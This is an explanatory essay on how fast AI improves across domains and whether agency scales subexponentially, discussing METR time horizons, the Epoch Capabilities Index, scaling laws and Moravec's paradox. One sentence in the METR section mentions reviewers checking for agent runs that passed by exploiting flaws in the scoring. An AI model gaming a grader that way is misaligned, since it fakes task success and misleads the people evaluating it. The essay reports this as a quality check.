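# How fast AI improves in different domains, and whether agency scales subexponentially

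## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly at some kinds of work and slowly at others. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now match or exceed the average person on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, as O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Comparing them with the average person now understates what they can do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers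 had passed it, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Self-driving cars have a longer and slower history. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, says that commercial rides started in Phoenix in 2018 and that from 2020 anyone there could hail a car with nobody at the wheel. At the end of October 2026 the service covered 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), which still leaves out most of the country. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he took a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought at the time that the technology was very close.

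Some people conclude from contrasts like this one that agency in general scales subexponentially, meaning that its doubling time keeps getting longer and that it gains less from extra computing power and data than other abilities do. Agency here is the ability to pursue a goal through a sequence of actions in an environment that responds to them. Driving requires agency in this sense, while a multiple-choice exam requires hardly any. Karpathy himself drew a milder conclusion in October 2025, that agents would need about a decade of work before they could do an employee's job. It takes several more steps of argument to get from there to the claim that agency scales subexponentially.

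### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. There is one scale on which progress in different domains is comparable.
2. On that scale, agency is improving more slowly than knowledge and reasoning.
3. Slower improvement shows a subexponential form of growth.
4. The form that growth takes over calendar time is also the form it takes with respect to compute or data.

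The conclusion follows only if all four hold, and the sections below test each one separately. Each is plausible but not obvious.

Comparing how fast AI improves in different domains requires a common scale. Science exam scores are percentages, which stop at 100, while self-driving cars can be measured by miles between human interventions, which have no fixed maximum. One candidate for a shared unit is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes skilled people) that an AI completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. O'Neill and colleagues convert that figure into a claim that AI systems in general become over three times more capable each year, though they add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. Their arithmetic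 is right, but they use tasks from software and research work to represent every kind of capability.

People call a domain "slower" when it is far behind, when it is improving at a low rate, or when its rate of improvement is falling. One of these can be true without the others. METR, the research organisation behind the time-horizon work, compared several domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Models were far worse at operating websites and desktop programs than at writing software, but they were improving at a similar rate on both. Tesla's driving software was improving at a lower rate than either. METR did not find clearly subexponential progress in any domain. Improvement at a low rate can still be exponential, just as a savings account that pays 2 per cent grows exponentially even as it falls further behind one that pays 7 per cent.

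Over time, developers add chips, but they also add data, change their training methods and, for self-driving cars, replace the sensors. A curve of progress against calendar time combines the effects of all these changes, so we need further evidence to say how much of the rise came from compute.

The question matters mainly for forecasts of when AI will automate work, including AI research itself. METR points out that the date and speed of automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. If agency is one of them, the timing would depend on how fast agency improves. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues measured a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model. A working month is 167 hours, roughly six and a half doublings away. At a constant seven months per doubling, reaching it would take a little under four years. If each doubling took a fifth longer than the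 one before, it would take between six and seven years.

### Benchmarks, and what they test

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so researchers can compare different models on the same test. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions with an answer key. Others give the model a task to do on a working computer, then run a program to check whether it succeeded.

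A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it no longer separates them. Kwa and colleagues observe that this happens faster and faster. Saturation matters here because it can look like a slowdown. Suppose that successive models score 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent. Each fails half as often as the one before, but the gain in points drops from 25 to 12.5, so the curve on a chart flattens. METR notes that Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, and others have found S-shaped curves of this sort when they plot benchmark scores against time, model size or compute. The flat top of the S comes from the limit of the test, so it doesn't show whether the underlying ability has stopped growing.

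Measuring in hours instead of percentages only delays the problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A suite needs many tasks that the best models fail, but long tasks are expensive to write and to time with human experts.

Benchmarks are also biased in both directions. Some designers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which, as Kwa and colleagues say, skews any comparison with people. METR worries about the opposite effect. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks in domains that are about to see progress anyway. If so, the record leaves out the slow domains, which the argument about agency most depends on.

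The argument also relies on a division of tests into knowledge, reasoning and agentic ones. An example of each makes the division clearer.

A knowledge test requires something the model has already learned. Kwa and colleagues' shortest example task, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script: run.sh, run.txt, run.py or run.md. The answer is run.sh, and someone who doesn't know this won't work it out by thinking harder.

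A question in a reasoning test supplies nearly all the information needed, and the difficulty is in working out the answer. METR's comparison includes mock versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours. An easy question in that general style would be to find the last two digits of 7 raised to the power 2026. Nobody knows the answer from memory, but it can be worked out because the last two digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 07, 49, 43, 01. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is the second number in the cycle, 49.

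An agentic test gives the model a goal, a set of tools and an environment that changes in response to what it does. One task in the suite Kwa and colleagues used starts from a working program that tests trading strategies on past data. The model must rewrite parts of it to run on a graphics chip, aiming to make it 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions. A skilled person needs about eight hours. The model repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the error messages, measures the speed and tries something else, and a bad decision in the first hour can spoil the rest of the work.

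The categories overlap, mostly because agentic tasks also require knowledge and reasoning. The programming task above requires a lot of both, including knowledge about graphics chips, so failing it doesn't necessarily show a lack of agency. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 32 failed runs by the OpenAI model o1 and attributed 7 to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic and 16 to giving up too early. A low score on an agentic benchmark doesn't distinguish between these causes.

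### Where the compute goes

"Compute" means the arithmetic operations that computers perform to build and run a model. Developers use it in three places, and the claim that agency gains less from compute could mean something different in each.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. Karpathy, in the interview with Patel, distinguishes the many facts the network learns this way from the general procedures it picks up for solving problems, such as learning a pattern from a few examples in the user's message. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts and that agents might do better with fewer of them.

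The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score, and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. This is the more obvious way to train an agent, and OpenAI tried it early. Karpathy worked there on a system meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. By his account, it failed because a network that starts from nothing and presses keys more or less at random almost never completes a task, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model that pretraining has already taught something about what web pages are and what buttons do. Compute spent on pretraining therefore contributes to agency as well, and it is hard to tell how much of an agent's ability comes from each stage.

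The third place is inference, which means running the finished model. A model uses more compute when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or works through hundreds of steps on a task. Results can depend heavily on how much compute the model is allowed to use. For its own software and research tasks, METR gave models enough that their performance levelled off. But it warns that public leaderboards for other benchmarks mix results from different set-ups, which may not be comparable.

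The balance between these uses shifts over time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that earlier models in OpenAI's GPT series were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 reversed this pattern in 2025. GPT-5 looks out of place on a plot of ability against pretraining compute alone.

### Scaling laws and the growth of compute

More compute and data have, in the words of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, "consistently led to better performance". A scaling law puts a number on the improvement. It is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, and it relates a model's error or performance to its size, its data or its training compute. The usual form is a power law:

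error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants that come from the fit. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11 per cent. Each step would take ten times as much compute as the last and remove slightly less error in absolute terms. So returns diminish even when the law holds perfectly. To set agency apart from knowledge or reasoning, one would have to show that its returns diminish faster than theirs.

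The error in such formulas is typically the error in predicting text. The formulas don't show how a given drop in that error changes the chance of finishing an eight-hour programming task.

To convert compute into calendar time, we need to know how fast compute has grown. Epoch AI, in figures updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. It has therefore doubled every 5.2 months and grown about 10,000-fold over the whole period. Epoch AI has given a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly factor, which means doubling about every 4.6 to 6.0 months. Across AI models of all kinds, it finds a similar growth factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly from higher spending.

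If an ability, measured on a suitable scale, rises as the square root of training compute (an exponent of 0.5), and compute doubles every 5.2 months, the ability doubles every 10.4 months. With an exponent of 0.25, it doubles every 20.8 months. Both curves are exponential over time because compute has grown exponentially, and the lower exponent only makes the doubling time longer. If the growth of compute keeps slowing, the ability's doubling time keeps getting longer and its curve over time becomes subexponential, even though it responds to compute exactly as before.

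The second case could actually happen. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90 per cent interval: 2025 to 2029). They could compensate by training on more chips. If they don't, progress over calendar time may slow in every domain at once, for a reason unrelated to agency.

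The 5-times figure is also for language models, and applying it to cars would require further evidence. Patel suggests in the same interview that driving software probably uses much smaller models than office work does, because it has to react almost at once. The compute behind robotaxis may have grown at quite a different rate.

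## What agency means and whether it is one capability

The claim that agency is improving slowly implies that agency is one capability with one rate of progress. The definition used so far excludes a program that labels photographs, because nothing responds to its labels, but it still covers a wide range of systems, from a robot vacuum cleaner to a program that spends eight hours rewriting software.

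Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, find it hard to rank agents on a single scale and instead describe each one by a profile of seven capacities: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing between them, planning and monitoring itself over time, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. A vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up would score low overall, but above zero.

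Their list describes what makes something an agent. A list of what makes agentic tasks hard for AI is more useful for comparing rates of progress, and five abilities account for most of that difficulty.

### Five components

The most obvious part of agency is carrying out many steps without a fatal error. An agent that books a trip has to get the dates, names and payment right, and one mistake can ruin the booking. Longer tasks give the agent more chances to make mistakes, but how quickly the risk of failure grows depends on whether it can fix them.

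Recovering from mistakes is a separate skill from planning. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu et al., 2026) scored the two separately for 15 models handling simulated customer requests at a bank. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same on planning, 84.1 and 84.3 out of 100, but 37.9 and 69.4 on recovery. Recovery is scored only on runs in which the model made an error, so the two models were not recovering from the same errors, which may explain some of the 31.5-point gap.

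Some agents also have to perceive and control things in real time. A model driving a car can't think for a minute about a cyclist, as it could about a web page, because the cyclist keeps moving.

Another part of agency is choosing sensible subgoals without feedback. Someone starting a business may decide to spend the first two months interviewing customers and not find out for a year whether that was wise, whereas a programmer who breaks something usually finds out when the tests run.

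The last component is learning during the task. New employees pick up a firm's software and habits as they work, whereas AI developers pay for training that rehearses particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can match people generally is not imminent. This dilemma is a bit too neat, since rehearsed skills can be worth paying for in the meantime, but developers were still using rehearsal to make up for models' limited ability to learn on the job, which people do routinely.

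### Four hard cases

A chess engine, a self-driving car, a coding agent and a chatbot need these components in very different amounts.

| | Many steps without fatal error | Real-time perception and control | Recovery from mistakes | Subgoals without feedback | Learning during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No | Limited: a lost queen stays lost | Little: it can search ahead | No |
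| Self-driving car | Yes, over a vast number of small decisions | Yes | For drifting in a lane, not for a collision | Little | Little |
| Coding agent working for hours | Yes | Hardly any | Yes, and it can usually undo changes | Some | Yes, in unfamiliar code |
| Chatbot answering one hard question | Only within its reasoning | No | Only within its reasoning | Some | Hardly any |

The chess engine fits the definition: it has a goal and takes a long sequence of actions, and an opponent responds to each one. But it also knows the rules and the position exactly, and it can try out a line of play in memory before committing to a move. Epoch AI relays a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that if METR's time-horizon method had used chess instead of software, AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative,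 but whatever the exact figure, anyone who had generalised from chess in 1995 would have thought that agency was nearly solved.

Generalising from driving risks the same mistake in the opposite direction. Chai and Railton note that the passenger supplies the destination, while the car has to make split-second decisions without consulting anyone. Its subgoals, such as changing lanes or stopping at a light, are short and limited in variety. The hard part is seeing correctly and reacting at once, with an extremely low rate of serious error.

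A coding agent faces nearly the opposite demands from a self-driving car. It reads text, doesn't have to act in real time, and can restore an earlier version if its changes turn out badly. But it has to pursue a goal for hours, find its way around unfamiliar code, and decide what to try next. Both systems must get through many steps without a fatal error, though far fewer errors are fatal in software. Slow progress in driving could therefore come from the demands of real-time perception or the consequences of a crash, which would hardly affect a coding agent.

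An agent's weakest component limits it only on tasks that need that component. Many jobs need every component, so a system that plans brilliantly but never learns on the job will still disappoint as an employee. Most programming, however, doesn't need the component that driving depends on most.

The chatbot is a borderline case. Nothing in its environment responds until it has finished, so by the definition it isn't acting as an agent. Yet a long chain of reasoning has many steps, in which the model can make and correct errors. If the same model writes its answer in Lean and reads the proof checker's error messages, its environment does respond, so the task is agentic even though the mathematics is the same. The distinction between reasoning and agency therefore depends partly on which tools a model has.

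### Predicting agents from exam scores

If agency were a wholly separate ability, a model's exam scores would be a poor guide to its performance as an agent. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) ran an early test of this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They gathered the scores of 77 openly available models, from 21 families, on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and a few other things. They then used principal component analysis to look for weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent.

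They used a model's values on these three sums, S₁, S₂ and S₃, to predict how well it would do as an agent:

agent score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

The β's and α are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. To test the formula, they set aside the best tenth of the models on each of two agent benchmarks and fitted it to the rest. They then predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Both sets of predictions were accurate, even though the held-out models were well ahead of the others. Programming scores had large weights in the fits for both benchmarks.

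The study also found that, within a family of models, the sums rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If agent scores depend on the same sums, then compute improves agents in the same way it improves exam results. But the link is indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed the compute behind the models in question. The agent test also consists of only three predictions about two models, on the agent tasks of the time.

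In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) did something similar with newer models and harder tasks, such as fixing real bugs and answering questions by browsing the web. From a pool of almost 60,000 short, non-agentic questions, they picked the 100 that best predicted scores on each of four agentic benchmarks. They predicted each of 14 models' scores using data from the other 13, with an average error of 3.8 percentage points. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores (1 means the order is exactly right) averaged 0.81, but was only 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks.

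SWE-bench Verified is purely textual, yet 65 of the 100 questions that best predicted scores on it test image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most sharply. So the method seems to work largely by identifying which models are strong overall, which is compatible with bug-fixing and solving visual puzzles being different skills.

This is a general problem with correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two belong to different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that these figures are inflated when the models span many years, because newer models are better at almost everything. Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that two abilities improve at the same rate, because models could rank in the same order on both while one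 ability doubles every year and the other every five years.

Among models of similar strength, agent performance is less closely tied to general ability. *APTBench* (2025) reports that general benchmarks do not predict agent performance well, but this is partly because strong models all scored near the top of the general benchmarks. Similar models ranged from about 20 to over 60 on SWE-bench Verified. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score similarly on ordinary mathematics benchmarks but differ clearly when the mathematics requires interaction.

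The most detailed evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who tried to predict each model's success on the banking tasks from seven general scores, fitting the formula only to models from other families. The predictions had 38 per cent less squared error than guessing the average. Adding scores for how the model behaved at each stage, such as planning or monitoring its progress, raised that reduction to 73 per cent. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the behaviour scores come from the same runs as the results. The general scores were best at predicting planning and the choice of actions, and worst at predicting recovery and knowing when to stop. The study covered only fifteen models in one simulated bank, but the result fits the idea that general ability carries over to some components of agency more than to others.

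### General capability and "Claudiness"

In the same study, Claude models tended to do better on agentic tasks than their general scores predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell almost 14 points short. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a related pattern in 2025. It applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted from 39 benchmarks. The analysis kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in the many missing scores with estimates based on similar models.

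A general component, with positive weights on every benchmark listed, captured about half of the variation. That share depends a lot on the sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, and interprets this partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three separable abilities instead.

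Besides the general component, only one component in Epoch AI's data stood out from noise, and it barely did. Its largest positive weights were on agentic benchmarks: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33). It had negative weights on two tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of the analyst noticed that this component, which had first looked like a dimension for agency, instead distinguished Claude models from others. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 was among the lowest.

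Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Both explanations predict similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

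In the deep world, agency can hardly follow a growth law of its own. In the contingent world it can lag, but its pace depends on how much developers spend on it, so a period of slow progress may reflect their priorities more than any property of agency.

These profiles can also change quickly. Epoch AI's May 2026 follow-up, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, found that Claude still had an advantage in software, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level in mathematics, closer than earlier versions.

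### Moravec's paradox

An older reason to expect acting to be harder for machines than thinking comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, whereas it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. He argued that seeing and walking feel easy to people because they inherit abilities that animals have been refining for up to a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

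Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that this explanation needs revising, because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far better than people do. Evolution also cannot have written skills directly into the brain. Storing the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, and the whole human genome holds around 400 megabytes. Genes can instead specify the brain's layout and how it learns. Erdil proposes that evolution most strongly optimized the learning of skills that are both old and highly valuable for survival and reproduction, and that AI systems need more data to compensate for their worse methods of learning those skills.

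People differ little from one another where evolution has pushed everyone close to the limit. His rule of thumb is therefore that tasks on which the best people far outperform the typical person, given equal training, should be automated earlier. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and substantial parts of senior management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Progress in mathematics has certainly matched his prediction.

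Senior management, though, is among the most agentic kinds of office work. Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox implies that dexterity and perception are hard for AI, but it doesn't imply that long-term planning is. Yet an Epoch AI podcast in which Erdil took part uses the same paradox to explain why agency and common sense remain challenging for AI. The paradox therefore leads to different forecasts depending on whether agency means moving through the physical world or running a project.

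*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes the more basic objection that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for difficulty to people and to machines. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They ignore the many that are easy for both, like measuring the brightness of an image, and those that are hard for both, like deciphering a lost script. With those left out, the remaining tasks would seem to support the paradox even if it were false. The essay concludes that the paradox has no predictive power. That seems slightly too harsh on Erdil, who named an order in advance, though software and mathematics were already strong candidates when he wrote.

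Even a correct ordering of capabilities by difficulty would not show how fast AI will improve at each one. Computer vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, deep learning on graphics chips sharply improved object recognition, using ideas that had mostly existed since the 1980s. A curve fitted to the previous twenty years of slow progress would not have predicted this improvement.

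## How progress in different domains is put on one scale

A common scale needs a unit that means the same thing in every domain and at every level of performance. Almost every benchmark reports a percentage, which meets neither requirement.

Every test has a floor, where it can't distinguish weak models from weaker ones. A model that knows nothing will still score about 25 per cent on a multiple-choice exam with four options. On a set of programming tasks that are all too hard, a model that nearly succeeds gets the same zero as one that can't read the code. Scores at or near the maximum hide further improvement. Between these extremes, a gain of ten points can reflect a small improvement or a large one, depending on how many questions the test has at that level of difficulty.

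Suppose two tests have ten questions each, with difficulties from 1 to 10, and three successive models can answer everything up to levels 4, 5 and 6 respectively. One test has a question at every level, so the models score 40, 50 and 60 per cent. The other has five questions at level 6 and one each at levels 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, so the same models score 20, 30 and 80 per cent. Someone comparing the scores would conclude that progress was steady in one domain and accelerating in the other. A comparison between a science exam and an agentic benchmark can go wrong in the same way.

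A percentage point also matters more in some domains than in others. Going from 98 to 99 per cent halves the number of failures, which makes little difference to an exam candidate but a great deal of difference for a self-driving car.

### METR's time horizon

METR grades tasks by how long they take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

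The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The choice matters because people's times vary so much. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25 per cent higher.

These times measure how long a task takes someone new to the project. In Kwa and colleagues' study of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a competent freelancer new to the project, and perhaps ten minutes for someone who works on it every day.

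Next, METR runs AI agents on the tasks. Each agent is a model with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. In the 2025 study, METR ran each agent about eight times on every task, and it now runs each one six times. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Some tasks instead produce a score, such as how fast the finished code runs, for which METR sets a pass mark at human level. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

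An agent's runs on the same task usually agree. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83 per cent of sets of runs by one agent on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the number of runs suggests, and a precise estimate requires many different tasks.

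METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, and t is the time the task takes a human. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) equals one half when x is 0. The fit supplies the constants h and β. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and p is one half, whatever the value of β, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, a step from one minute to two counts the same as a step from four hours to eight.

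Suppose a hypothetical model attempts ten half-hour tasks, ten two-hour tasks and ten eight-hour tasks, six times each. It succeeds in 46 of the 60 half-hour runs (77 per cent), 30 of the two-hour runs (50 per cent) and 14 of the eight-hour runs (23 per cent). With base-2 logarithms, where one unit is one doubling of task length, the best fit is h = 120 minutes and β ≈ 0.6. A half-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so x is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, which matches the model's success rate on half-hour tasks.

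The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which σ equals 0.8. At that length, x is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is about 2.3 doublings. Halving 120 minutes 2.3 times gives about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon. This ratio is typical of the models in the original study.

Both horizons come from the same pair of constants, so they are not separate measurements. METR (2026) notes that a model's 80 per cent horizon can therefore go down when the model gets better at tasks so long that it usually fails them. The new successes flatten the curve at the long end, and because there is only one slope, the curve flattens at the short end too.

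### When longer tasks are not harder

Suppose β were 0.2 instead of 0.6, with the horizon still at two hours. The model would then succeed on 60 per cent of half-hour tasks and 40 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be about one minute. Two hours would still be the correct 50 per cent horizon, but it would be of very little use for predicting which tasks the model could do.

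A low slope also exaggerates progress. If the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) rise by x at every task length, the horizon doubles x/β times, where β is the slope. Raising success on two-hour tasks from 50 to 55 per cent, for example, increases the log-odds by 0.2. The same increase at every task length doubles the horizon when β is 0.2, but lengthens it by only about a quarter when β is 0.6. One domain can therefore have a much shorter doubling time than another even though success rates are improving equally in both, so comparing doubling times for web browsing and programming requires checking their slopes first.

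When the slope is zero, task length has no bearing on success and the horizon doesn't exist. Video questions come close to this. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried its method on these questions, it found little correlation between the time people needed and the models' success, and doubted that the measure was sound there. This is likely because people spend much of their time watching. Someone may have to watch forty minutes of film to answer an easy question about one scene, but that doesn't make the question harder for a model that can take in the whole film at once.

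METR tries to keep tasks that many people could split up and do in parallel out of its suite. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, or searching ten million words for one fact as a long task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

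On METR's software tasks, how long a task takes a human predicts AI success well, but this may not hold in other domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and they suggest that human time may not be the best way to grade robotics tasks. In driving, for example, an hour on an empty motorway is not obviously harder than two minutes at a crowded junction. The time horizon may therefore work worst in robotics, the domain people most often cite to show that agency improves slowly.

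### A larger suite and its upper limit

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have times measured from human attempts, and the other times are estimates.

The revision changed the models' estimated horizons even though the models were the same. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes. Because the estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. This problem is milder than the similar one with percentages.

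The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But much of that precision was lost with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

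Intervals get this wide when a model can do most of the tasks in the suite. The curve gives the task length at which the success rate falls to one half. If the model still succeeds on many of the longest tasks, that length is near or beyond the longest in the suite, and a handful of very hard tasks determine the estimate. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

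Choices in the analysis also matter more for the most recent models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that pulls fitted constants away from extreme values. METR (2026) reports that the correction cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Such a mistake could by itself make recent progress appear to speed up or slow down.

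In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks raise the upper limit of what METR can measure.

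### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses the same S-shaped curve without timing anyone. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope, which is high when the benchmark sharply separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together by finding the values that best fit the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Psychologists call this approach item response theory and use it to compare people who have sat different versions of an exam.

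The scale is useful because it lets us compare two models that have not taken the same tests. Suppose that model A scores 27 per cent on a benchmark and model B scores 73 per cent. With a slope of 1, A is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and B is one unit above it, so B is two units above A. If B scores 27 per cent on a harder benchmark with the same slope, and model C scores 73 per cent on it, then C is two units above B and four above A, even if A was retired before the harder benchmark existed.

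The ECI's zero and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. So it makes no sense to ask how long ECI scores take to double.

Nguyen and Fithian describe the trade-off between the two measures. METR ties capability to something outside the test results, namely hours of human work, which makes its numbers easy to interpret but limits it to tasks that someone can time. Epoch AI can combine many more benchmarks, but a unit of ECI has no meaning outside the index. Even a high rank on the index may not carry over to a particular job. The two leading models on it in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees in a test described by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

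The ECI also gives each model a single score across all domains, which makes it hard to compare progress between them. Epoch AI could fit one index to agentic benchmarks and another to exams, but each would have its own arbitrary unit. If the agentic index rose by five and the exam index by ten, that would not show that models were improving twice as fast at exams.

### Whether the units are equal

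On an interval scale, such as a thermometer's, each unit represents the same amount of change anywhere on the scale. Some critics argue that no measure of AI capability has this property. Their argument matters for claims about subexponential growth, because a curve's shape depends on how its vertical axis is spaced.

The table shows four invented models, released a year apart, on three axes. All four have a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example.

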